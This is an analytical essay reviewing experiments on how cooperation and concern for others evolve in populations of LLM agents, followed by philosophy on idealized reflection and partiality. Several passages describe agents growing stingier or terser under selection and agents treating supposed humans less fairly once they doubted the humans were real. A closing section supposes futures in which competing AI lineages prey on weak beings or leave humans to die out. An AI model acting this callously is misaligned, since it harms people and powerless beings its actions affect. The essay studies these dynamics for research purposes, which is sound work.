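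Over ten generations, cooperation rose in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then collapsed. The three Claude runs in which cooperation rose began with average gifts of 50, 53 and 54 percent, and the other two began with 44 and 47 percent. Cooperation may need a critical mass, as it does among tit-for-tat players, but five runs are too few to show where the threshold lies.

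The decline in cooperation among GPT-4o agents depended on the game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated games with each other in a network. Cooperation lasted through 100 generations, though its stability varied with the shape of the network. Unlike the donor game, repeated games allow direct reciprocity.

It isn't clear how much of the change in the donor game came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In Price's equation, that difference belongs to the transmission term. If a model makes every strategy slightly kinder when rewriting it, cooperation will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility but did not test it.

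### A market with and without selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

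One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a short chunk of text) an agent wrote. A third condition had no money, and each round the experiment replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
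|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose even without selection (last row), so selection may not explain the whole rise under fines. The rise without selection probably happened because the model tends to make instructions more elaborate when it rewords them, though ten runs are too few to rule out chance. Accuracy still ended significantly higher under fines than without selection, and far lower under token charges.

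The collapse under token charges is the more important result, because that market did not penalize accuracy or reward mistakes. A typical early agent wrote 309 tokens and so lost 209 units per round, and it went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with terse instructions lasted longer and left more copies, but a model that doesn't write out its working gets more sums wrong. By the end, instructions included lines like "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. No agent planned this, since none knew the market's rules or learned how well it was doing.

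Concern for outsiders could disappear in the same way. If agents need extra reasoning to notice whom their actions affect, a market that charges for reasoning would select against concern, even if no customer wanted a callous agent. Concern could instead spread as a side effect, if the habits that make an agent attentive to customers also make it attentive to everyone else. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely, because its agents never dealt with one another or with anyone they could harm.

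### Why the size of the population matters

A stingy agent can outperform its neighbors and still do worse than agents elsewhere, so whether it spreads depends on which agents it is compared with. Huynh, Pham and colleagues found this effect with five commercial models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026).

In their game, six agents at a table start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. An equal split of the target comes to 20 units each, or 2 per round.

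Two agents at the same table face the same pool and the same catastrophe, so their payoffs can differ only through what each contributes. Unless a shortfall makes the catastrophe certain, an agent that gives less than its tablemates can expect to earn more than they do, even if it ruins everyone at the table, including itself. The model Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always gave 2 units in every round.

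Suppose one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents, and a shortfall carries a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. At the Qwen agent's table the pool ends at 118 units and misses the target. The Qwen agent has 22 units left and each Gemini agent 20, but they keep them only one time in ten, so on average they get 2.2 and 2. At tables without the Qwen agent, every Gemini agent gets 20. If tablemates are drawn at random, the averages are:

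| Size of population | Qwen agent | Average Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (one table) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

In a population of six, every Gemini agent suffers from the shortfall, so the Qwen agent comes out ahead and others copy it. With even one more agent, some Gemini agents avoid the shortfall, and their success counts in Gemini's favor. The example exaggerates the contrast, since tables with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 actual games.

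Huynh and colleagues measured the models' payoffs in real games and then calculated what would happen if agents tended to copy higher earners. When the whole population played in one group, selection favored Qwen. At a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, groups made up of the models that selection favored reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if the model were picked at random. In larger populations, starting at seven or eight agents, selection favored Gemini when the risk was 50 or 90 percent but still favored Qwen when it was 10 percent. The winners could also change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the five models, so the effect of population size is better established than the ranking.

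Gemini's success in the larger populations spread a habit of contributing an equal share, but it doesn't show that selection favored concern for others. Four of the five models, including Gemini, also contributed when the risk was zero and their contributions couldn't help anyone. Under neutrally worded instructions, Gemini contributed an average of about 20 units at zero risk, but only 1.4 when the instructions added that only its own payoff mattered.

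Group size and population size have different effects. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to play either for the group or for itself. Users tended to copy the choices of those who earned more. The population stayed at 512, but the agents played in groups of either 4 or 64.

| Game | Users playing for the group: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Payoff, from worst (0%) to best (100%): groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
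|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public-goods game, each contribution doubles and the whole group shares the result. For each unit given, a contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half the users play for the group, about one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of such users, and its success attracts imitators. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion.

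In Gross and colleagues' model, by contrast, larger groups favored universal cooperation. The difference probably comes from reputation. Gross's agents could see who had contributed and reward them individually, while the agents in Willis and colleagues' simulation saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. AI descendants who dealt with one another anonymously and in large numbers would be more like Willis's agents.

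Selection can also act on whole groups. Huynh and colleagues describe an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which instructions evolved toward selfishness when individual agents competed, but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

### Cooperation with partners and teammates

When the same two agents meet many times, selection among today's models usually favors cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each model did this under three styles of prompt, giving twelve combinations. In a simulated population of 12 agents, those with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent until only one type remained.

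Without selection, a type takes over as often as its starting share would suggest. This gives a baseline for the results:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Takeovers when agents make no mistakes | Takeovers when 10% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

The ranges cover all twelve combinations. When the types started in equal numbers and agents made no mistakes, the cooperative type won most often in ten combinations and the neutral type in the other two. Mistakes helped the aggressive type in all twelve, probably because one accidental refusal can set off retaliation. Even in the worst case, where aggressive agents started as the majority and agents made mistakes, only three combinations produced more takeovers by aggressive agents than the baseline.

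The winning cooperators helped selectively. Under one prompt, the cooperative strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with one another in every round, but with aggressive strategies in less than 3 percent of rounds. They could drive out aggressive agents because they stopped helping those who gave nothing back. The same rule would exclude anyone unable to give something back.

GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies were the most cooperative and Gemini 2.5 Flash's the most aggressive. But each company's models also turned their own strategies into code, so differences in coding may explain part of the gap. The two Google models differed a lot from each other. The companies also ranked differently in the donor game, where OpenAI's model came last.

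Competition between groups can change how agents treat their partners even without selection. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put six agents in a tournament, either as individuals or in two teams of three. They based the design on Efferson and colleagues' work on repeated interactions and group competition. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

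| Model | Everyone plays for itself | Teams, but only outsiders meet | Teams, and everyone meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperation was highest when agents had rivals outside the team and also met their teammates. Most of the increase came from games between teammates. Cogito treated teammates and outsiders much more alike, but it understood the game less well.

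No agent died or left copies in this tournament. The agents were told to pursue a high team score, and that goal is enough to explain the pattern. Two teammates who cooperate earn 3 points each, or 6 for the team. If only one cooperates, the team gets 5, and if neither does, it gets 2. An agent therefore helps its team by cooperating with a teammate, whatever the teammate does. Against an outsider, refusing to cooperate always earns the team more in that round. The experiment shows how instructions to compete can produce cooperation limited to teammates, but not whether selection would preserve it.

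### Different moral circles in competition

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing moral circles directly. It simulates a hunter-gatherer society that starts with eight agents, two of each of four types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have offspring, who inherit their parents' type. The table counts the runs in which each type still had members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

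| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and gave what they saved to their own children. Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's types. Reciprocal agents then sometimes mistook a helpful agent for a selfish one and refused to work with it, while universal agents didn't have to judge anyone and were hard to misread. This supports the idea that kindness can be a useful rule of thumb when it is difficult to tell who will return a favor.

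The evidence is thin, though. If hiding the types made no difference to universal agents, a result at least this favorable to them would still occur about one time in seven. The researchers also assigned each agent's concern through its instructions, and offspring inherited it exactly, so concern could not fade from one generation to the next.

In these experiments, every being that an agent could care about was another player or a player's child. A newborn can't return a favor, but it may grow up to hunt with its parents. None of the experiments includes a being that can never help, harm or reward anyone, so none measures concern for such beings.

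### A test with a powerless bystander

Researchers could measure such concern by adding a bystander that never plays to the donor game. In each round, a player can take a small amount from the bystander, which harms the bystander much more than it benefits the player. A player who spares the bystander gives up that income.

The smaller the sacrifice, the longer the experiment has to run. Suppose agents leave copies in proportion to their income, each earns 100 units per generation from other players, and half of them always spare the bystander. If taking from the bystander brings in 10 more units, the sparing agents would fall from 50 to about 28 percent of the population in ten generations. If it brings in only 1 more unit, they would still make up 47.5 percent after ten generations and would take about a hundred to fall to 27 percent. The population should also contain hundreds of agents,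 because luck alone can decide which type takes over a population of twelve.

Several comparisons would help to identify why agents spare the bystander:

| Comparison | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Survivors chosen by income or by lottery | Whether selection changes the treatment of the bystander, or the model's habits of rewriting do |
| Other players can or can't see how an agent treats the bystander | Whether reputation sustains the kindness |
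| The sacrifice protects the bystander or makes no difference to it | Whether agents respond to the bystander's interests or pay out of habit |
| Bystanders never become players or occasionally do | Whether kindness survives as a rule of thumb for finding future partners |

If selection doesn't favor kindness to the powerless, agents should stop sparing the bystander when nobody can see them, and they should stop sooner when sparing it requires a larger sacrifice. If they kept sparing it, the comparison with the lottery would help explain why. When the model rewrites strategies, it might add kindness faster than selection removes it. Or kindness might be linked to another trait that selection favors, as accuracy was linked to the number of tokens in the simulated market.

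The hardest part would be making the bystander matter. If it were only a number in a program, an agent that realized this would have no moral reason to spare it. Wang and colleagues' agents treated supposed humans less fairly once they doubted that the humans were real. Researchers could give the choice real consequences by donating money to an animal shelter for every unit left with the bystander, and by letting agents check that earlier donations had arrived. They could then give the surviving agents a new task that affected a different powerless being, to test whether the agents had kept a general concern or only a rule for this game.

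## What idealized reflection is and whether it widens concern

Even if someone ran the bystander experiment perfectly, we would learn only which values selection favors. We still wouldn't know whether present people should welcome those values, and it isn't obvious which standards to judge them by.

Our present opinions are a poor standard for judging our descendants' values. The Greeks who honored Pythion for killing seven enemies might have found modern concern for foreigners disloyal, and our opinions could be just as much a product of their time. If we treated every departure from them as a loss, our descendants could never correct our mistakes. The descendants' opinions are no better as a standard, because a lineage that selection had made ruthless would presumably approve of ruthlessness. The economist Robin Hanson complains that people who worry about AI want too much control over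 future values. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

Under idealized reflection, the standard is what a person would value if they had more information, time, consistency and imagination. It starts from the values people hold but allows that those values may be mistaken. For example, someone who ignores the suffering of fish because they think fish feel nothing might care about it after learning more.

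### Three versions of the idea

The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and revises whichever they trust less until everything fits together. One of Singer's best-known examples shows how this works. Suppose you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child only by ruining your new shoes. Many people hold all three of these beliefs:

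- You must ruin the shoes to save the child.
- You may buy such shoes even when the same money would save a child abroad.
- Distance makes no moral difference.

If the two cases differ only in distance, a consistent person has to give up at least one of the three beliefs. Someone who gives up the first has no duty to rescue strangers. Someone who gives up the second has demanding duties to the whole world, and someone who gives up the third has a moral circle that fades with distance. All three are consistent, and the method doesn't determine which of them chose correctly.

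Ideal-advisor theories instead rely on a better-informed version of the same person. In the philosopher Peter Railton's account, what is good for you is what a fully informed you would want your actual self to want. A dehydrated traveler may crave milk, but the advisor knows that water would help more. This approach works well when someone is mistaken about how to achieve a goal. It is less clear what the advisor would conclude about factory farming, because someone could know everything about a hen's pain and still have to decide how much it matters compared with cheap eggs.

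In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of idealized reflection for the whole species, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up closer together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. The choice to start from human wishes already draws a kind of moral circle, since animals and artificial minds would gain protection only if humans, on reflection, wanted them to have it.

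### Would everyone's reflection end in the same place?

The order of a person's experiences might affect the values they end up with. Suppose someone spends a year nursing a dying parent and later a year working at an animal sanctuary. The first year might convince them that love for particular people matters most, so that they then see the animals as a lesser concern. If the years came in the opposite order, they might see their parent as one suffering creature among billions. In both cases they would have had the same two experiences and would know the same facts.

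If a person's true values simply are whatever ideal reflection would produce, we have nothing independent to check a reflection procedure against, so we can't just say to use the best one. We can tell a good thermometer from a bad one only because there is a temperature to measure. People could choose their own procedures, but many would be torn between several, and some would choose to avoid inconvenient facts. Asking their idealized selves to choose is circular, and a bad procedure could easily pass that test, just as cult recruits often say that their indoctrination opened their eyes.

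The choice of procedure can also determine how wide the resulting circle is. People who have to imagine vividly what life is like for every being their choices affect will probably care about more of them, while people who have to imagine losing their own child may become more partial. Both exercises supply information and imagination, and no further fact settles how to balance them.

An ideal advisor might also be too strange to trust. A mind that understood the lives of billions of beings would use concepts we couldn't follow, and we might be unable to tell whether it had discovered something important or lost touch with everything we care about. Carlsmith observes that this distrust can spread from AIs to other humans, until we trust almost no one to steer the future safely, even by the values they would reach on reflection.

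These doubts don't make all values equally acceptable. Very few routes of reflection would lead an ordinary person to want animals tortured for no reason, so reflection could rule that out even if it had many possible endpoints. But different routes could easily lead to different views about how much an outsider counts.

### Singer's argument from reasons

Singer thinks that reasoning itself pushes people toward wider concern. The argument in *The Expanding Circle* goes roughly like this:

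1. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another.
2. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so I must give reasons that don't favor me.
3. In giving such reasons, I treat myself as one person among many whose interests matter equally.
4. My group is likewise only one among many, so this reasoning has no natural stopping point at its border.

Singer compares reasoning to counting. People may have begun to count for practical purposes, but the rules of arithmetic led them to results that nobody had foreseen or needed. Similarly, selection could favor the ability to reason because it is useful, and reasoning could then lead to conclusions that selection would never have favored directly.

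The pressure in the first step comes only from those who can demand a justification. Other members of my group and trading partners can demand one, but a hen can't. If I reason only to satisfy my audience, I don't need to consider anyone outside my circle of cooperation. The argument applies to hens only if I also care whether my reasons are good, regardless of who is listening.

The gap between the second and third steps is larger. Having to give general reasons stops me from claiming a privilege for myself alone, but it still allows a rule under which everyone favors their own. I can defend the rule "parents should put their own children first" to other parents without claiming to be special, because it gives every parent the same permission. AI lineages could similarly agree that each lineage should look after its own, and every lineage strong enough to do so might accept this.

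### Special ties as reasons

Partialists hold that relationships are themselves reasons to favor some people over others. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, Williams says, he has "one thought too many." His reason should simply be that she is his wife. Williams also thought that attachments like this give people their reasons for living, so a morality that required people to set them aside would undermine their interest in being moral.

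The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special reasons to attend to the other person's needs. Someone who treated a friend's needs exactly like a stranger's would not really value the friendship. If he is right, people who think harder about friendship will still see these special reasons as long as they still value their friends.

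Impartialists can reply that special ties are useful. Children do better when particular adults are devoted to them, so even someone who counted every child equally would want parents to favor their own. Partialists think this reply misses the point of love by treating it as an efficient way to distribute care. People who know all these arguments still disagree.

Ordinary moral judgment combines the two views. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) found that people judged someone who neglected a relative more harshly than someone who neglected a stranger. But when the person's role required impartiality, people thought better of those who helped a stranger instead of a relative.

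Partiality is also compatible with a wide moral circle. If members of a lineage gave each outsider's interests a thousandth of the weight they gave a fellow member's, a million outsiders would together matter as much as a thousand members. So partialists and impartialists can agree that outsiders count and disagree only about how much, although that difference could determine what happens to outsiders.

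### Children who start with wider circles

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that children often come to care about fewer beings as they learn to reason. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning widened moral circles. The review focuses on children between about 5 and 10 and on their judgments about whom people ought to help or protect.

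*How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies with a total of 1,140 participants across five countries. Children heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. Younger children in all five countries tended to say that every bystander had to help. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally still said that friends and strangers had to help, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger children to say so.

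Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter*, tested whether physical distance affects judgments about the duty to help, using 406 American children and adults. Participants saw pairs of strangers who lived either within walking distance or a plane flight apart, and said whether one would "have to" help the other. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant said yes.

| | First study: near | First study: far | Second study: near | Second study: far |
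|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children (about 6) | 41% | 26% | 65% | 53% |
| Older children (about 8) | 16% | 3% | 45% | 12% |
| Adults | 5% | 1% | 15% | 4% |

Distance clearly mattered to older children and much less to younger ones. But adults mostly denied that strangers had to help each other even when they lived nearby. So much of the change with age is that people feel less duty to any stranger, and some of it may only be that they read "have to" more strictly.

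The contrast is sharpest for animals. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save, in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. The table leaves out participants who couldn't decide.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog | 35% person, 28% dog | 85% person, 8% dog |
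| One person or one pig | 57% person, 18% pig | 93% person, 3% pig |

When choosing between one person and a hundred dogs, 71 percent of children saved the dogs and 61 percent of adults saved the person. Children and adults had similar beliefs about how intelligent the animals were and how much they could feel, so those beliefs don't explain the gap.

*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children favor humans less than adults do because they care less about intelligence. In the study, 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain were told a story about magical snow that had made some humans and monkeys clever and others not. Children were still less likely than adults to favor a human over an equally clever monkey, so adults seem to give more weight to species itself.

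The judgments about dogs and pigs didn't change significantly between the ages of 5 and 9, so that narrowing probably happens later, though the adults also grew up in a different period. In other research, older children give more stickers to strangers than younger children do, so conduct can become more generous while judgments about duty narrow. The exception most relevant to competing lineages comes from Marshall and Wilks's second study, which put the strangers into two invented groups with different shirts and customs. Participants of all ages then tended to think people had a stronger duty to help members of their own group. Among the younger children, the estimated chance of saying that someone had to help was 67 percent for an insider and 43 percent for an outsider.

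These findings weaken the idea that people begin with narrow concern and reason their way outward. They don't show that reasoning narrows concern, since children learn much else as they grow up. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues suggest that children may absorb social norms, learn that helping one person can leave less for another, or better understand ideas such as distance and kinship. An ideally informed adult would still know that resources are limited, so narrowing that came from learning this might survive reflection, while narrowing that came from copying other people might not survive once the adult noticed its source. The differences between Uganda and the United States suggest that culture strongly influences how people see duties to strangers.

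### Debunking partiality and debunking impartiality

Learning where a belief came from can also undermine it. In a debunking argument, someone claims that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, gives the example of people who discover they admire their cult leader only because of brainwashing. The leader could still be great, but the followers no longer have a reason to think so.

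In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use such an argument against partiality. They start from a problem that troubled the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which was that reason seemed to support both pursuing one's own good and giving everyone's good equal weight. Sidgwick therefore couldn't conclude that there was a single rational answer to what we ought to do, as Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*.

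De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution breaks the tie in favor of universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Natural selection would have led us to favor ourselves and our relatives whether or not we ought to. It doesn't explain as easily why anyone believes in universal benevolence, because acting on that belief wouldn't help anyone leave more descendants. They conclude that we grasp the principle through reason, an ability that evolved because it was useful for other things.

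Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a reply that reuses the title of the paper it answers, points out that selection should favor concern for oneself and one's relatives together. Pure egoism is as far from this as pure impartiality, so an egoist could claim the same protection from debunking. Sidgwick denied that a greater duty to one's own children is self-evident, but Crisp suspects that most rational people would disagree, and parents may appeal to self-evidence if impartialists may.

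The philosopher Sharon Street makes a more general argument that applies to all our values. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, then either natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, or our ancestors survived because they recognized them. In the first case, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our moral beliefs matched the truths. As for the second, it is simpler to suppose that certain attitudes helped our ancestors survive whether or not they were correct. Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, so there are no independent truths for us to have missed. She doesn't conclude that we know nothing about what is valuable.

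Kahane uses this wider threat to pose a dilemma for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Universal benevolence requires weighing everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so they also need beliefs such as that pain is bad. Evolution explains this belief at least as well as it explains partiality, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would have left few offspring. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and impartialists then have no basis for saying what is good for anyone. The obvious ways to defend that belief would also defend partiality.

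| Defense of the belief that pain is bad | The same defense of partiality |
|---|---|
| Careful reasoning confirms it | Many people say that careful reasoning confirms their special duties |
| We are more certain of it than of the debunking argument | Many parents are just as certain that they owe their children more |
| Value depends on our attitudes, so an evolved origin doesn't discredit it | Attachment to particular people is one of those attitudes |

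Kahane argues that if we can feel directly that pain is bad, this is a different source of moral knowledge from the general reasoning on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely. Knowing what pain feels like is also compatible with a debunking account of our belief that it is bad. Of the remaining positions, Kahane expects many people to prefer one in which pain is bad and values depend on attitudes, even though universal benevolence is hard to defend from that position.

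Impartial beliefs may also have debunking explanations. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that many societies came to share liberal values because people recognized that those values are correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers another explanation: many people gain from liberal rules, and people find it easier to empathize with others as societies become richer and suppress violence. Empathy evolved too, so it is no more reliable a guide to independent moral truth than affection for family is. The experiments by Henrich and colleagues suggest that trade could have had a similar effect, since dealing fairly with strangers benefits traders whether or not it is morally required.

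Cofnas adds that all these histories are speculative. Evolutionary accounts often explain a tendency, such as feeding one's own children, without explaining how it became a moral belief, such as that all parents ought to feed theirs. If a merely possible history can discredit a belief, someone can construct one that discredits universal benevolence, and if it can't, the case against partiality fails too.

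So neither side can gain much by exposing the origins of the other's values. The same applies to the values competition produces in AI descendants. If universal cooperators took over because open groups rewarded them, their success would be no better evidence that universal concern is right than a warlike lineage's success would be that loyalty is right.

### Where reflection would still leave people divided

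Learning where a value came from can change it even if there are no independent moral truths. Someone who hates a neighboring people because of a false rumor about disease has a reason to stop once they learn the truth. A mother who learns that kin selection shaped her love for her child usually goes on loving the child, because her love didn't depend on any belief about its origins. Reflection should therefore widen concern most reliably where false beliefs or ignorance had narrowed it, as when people exaggerate the danger from outsiders or don't know what animals feel.

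Idealized reflection should also support help that takes nothing from anyone. Crisp asks us to imagine two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness, and thinks any reasonable person will accept the extra happiness as a reason to choose that act. Many partialists could agree, because nothing they care about is at stake. Crisp is less sure that it is rational to prefer an outcome merely because the benefit goes to oneself rather than to someone else. That doubt is about self-interest, so it doesn't settle whether a parent may favor a child. Crisp also thinks philosophers should suspend judgment where others who are equally well informed disagree with them.

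When helping outsiders requires a real sacrifice, the result of reflection depends much more on the values a lineage starts with. Suppose three lineages could each give up 1,000 units of their own welfare to spare outsiders a loss of 50,000. A lineage that counts outsiders a tenth as much as its own members would value that loss at 5,000 and make the sacrifice. One that counts them a hundredth as much would value it at 500 and refuse, but it would change its mind if it discovered that the outsiders stood to lose 500,000, which it would value at 5,000. The third lineage gives outsiders no weight, so no discovery about their suffering would affect its decision, however carefully it reflected.

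## Which outcomes reflective present people would endorse, and why

The result of reflection depends heavily on the values people start with, so their current views matter. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 American adults in three waves and found more moral concern for the well-being of AIs in 2021 than they had predicted. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that one in five American adults believes some AI systems are already sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, and that 38 percent support legal rights for sentient AI. But research reviewed in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) finds that people still routinely exclude AIs from their moral circles. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), stipulating that an AI has subjective experience raises people's concern for it, though by less than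 one might expect.

In *Moral circle expansion* (2021), Anthis and Paez describe how people rank other beings. Family and friends come first, and members of other groups rank well below members of one's own. Highly sentient animals rank lower still. The natural environment ranks above less sentient animals, and villains rank last, below plants.

These answers don't measure reflective judgment. Concern is easy to express in a survey, and people often don't act on it. About 87 percent of American adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, but only 5 or 6 percent call themselves vegetarian. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI they didn't think was sentient. They harmed it in about 1.8 of 3 rounds, which the researchers interpret as reluctance, though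 it is more than half the time. Many of those who held back said harming the AI was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character, so their restraint may have had little to do with the AI's interests.

Answers also vary with who is asked. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* found less moral concern for AI among users of the online panel Prolific than in another sample, even after controlling for demographics. Attitudes may also change for reasons unrelated to better thinking. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert expected half of citizens to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm, and one reason for expecting support was that richer people can better afford it. Researchers could get closer to reflective judgment by giving people weeks to study the evidence and arguments, presenting these in different orders, and testing whether participants reach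 similar views and act on them.

### Four futures and four judges

Without such an experiment, we can ask what people with different moral outlooks would have reason to say. Suppose that a trillion powerful AI descendants share the world with ten billion humans and ten trillion simple worker programs. AIs do every job better than humans can, and the workers can neither return a favor nor fight back. Competition among the AI lineages might lead to any of these futures:

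| Future | How powerful lineages treat one another | How they treat the weak | Where humans stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring federation | They trade and keep the peace | They make sacrifices to protect them, and redesign any workers that suffer | Inside both circles, and governing Earth |
| Trading league | They trade and keep the peace | They take whatever is useful | Outside both circles; they lose Earth and die out |
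| Loyal clans | They are devoted to their own members and attack other clans | They protect their own and prey on the rest | Half belong to a clan that cherishes them; the rest have no protector |
| Boundless circle | They trade and keep the peace | They give every worker the same share as a person | Inside both circles, but too poor to live well |

An impartial consequentialist judges a future by how well everyone's life goes, giving equal weight to equal interests. A contractualist who follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles a society lives by. Even a powerless person's objection counts on this view, whereas under Gauthier's theory the weak get only what they can bargain for. A defender of special ties asks what happens to the people we love and whether they can still put their own families first. Someone who values character and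 motive asks what the AI descendants are like and why they act as they do.

| Future | Consequentialist | Contractualist | Defender of special ties | Judge of character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring federation | Good, unless happier minds could replace the humans | Acceptable | Acceptable if people can still favor their own | Best |
| Trading league | Depends on who can suffer | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Callous |
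| Loyal clans | Bad | Unacceptable | Right to be devoted, wrong to attack | Loyal but cruel |
| Boundless circle | Wasteful if workers feel nothing | Unacceptable if workers feel nothing | Unacceptable | Kind but unwise |

All four can approve of the caring federation, though the consequentialist would withdraw that approval if happier minds could replace the humans. The contractualist would approve only if humans have a say, because humans could reasonably object to a federation that kept them safe but ran their lives. The judge of character would think less of the federation if its members were kind only to protect their reputations.

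The trading league divides the judges most. Suppose each powerful AI's life is worth 10 units of welfare, for a total of 10 trillion. If each worker suffers as much as a powerful AI flourishes, the workers' lives add up to minus 100 trillion, and the league is a catastrophe. If the workers feel nothing, the consequentialist may consider it a great success. With these numbers, the league's expected gains and losses are equal if there is a 10 percent chance that the workers suffer. Ten billion humans with equally good lives would add only 0.1 trillion, so their extinction would barely affect the total. The contractualist and the defender of special ties don't accept that the league's gains can make up for a person's loss of life and home.

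Consequentialists also disagree about how much suffering matters. Anthis and Paez imagine choosing whether to create a world with a 99 percent chance of bliss for everyone and a 1 percent chance of lives full of extreme suffering. Some people would accept that gamble, while others would reject even a much smaller chance of such suffering. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, the trading league breaks even when the chance that the workers suffer is only 5 percent.

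Another question is whether the powerful AIs feel anything themselves. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that a total utilitarian shouldn't assume that AIs with strange goals would have worthless lives. A mind that wants only to make paperclips could still feel satisfaction when it makes one. Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. If he is wrong and the league's members feel nothing, a utilitarian who values only experience would see no benefit to offset human extinction.

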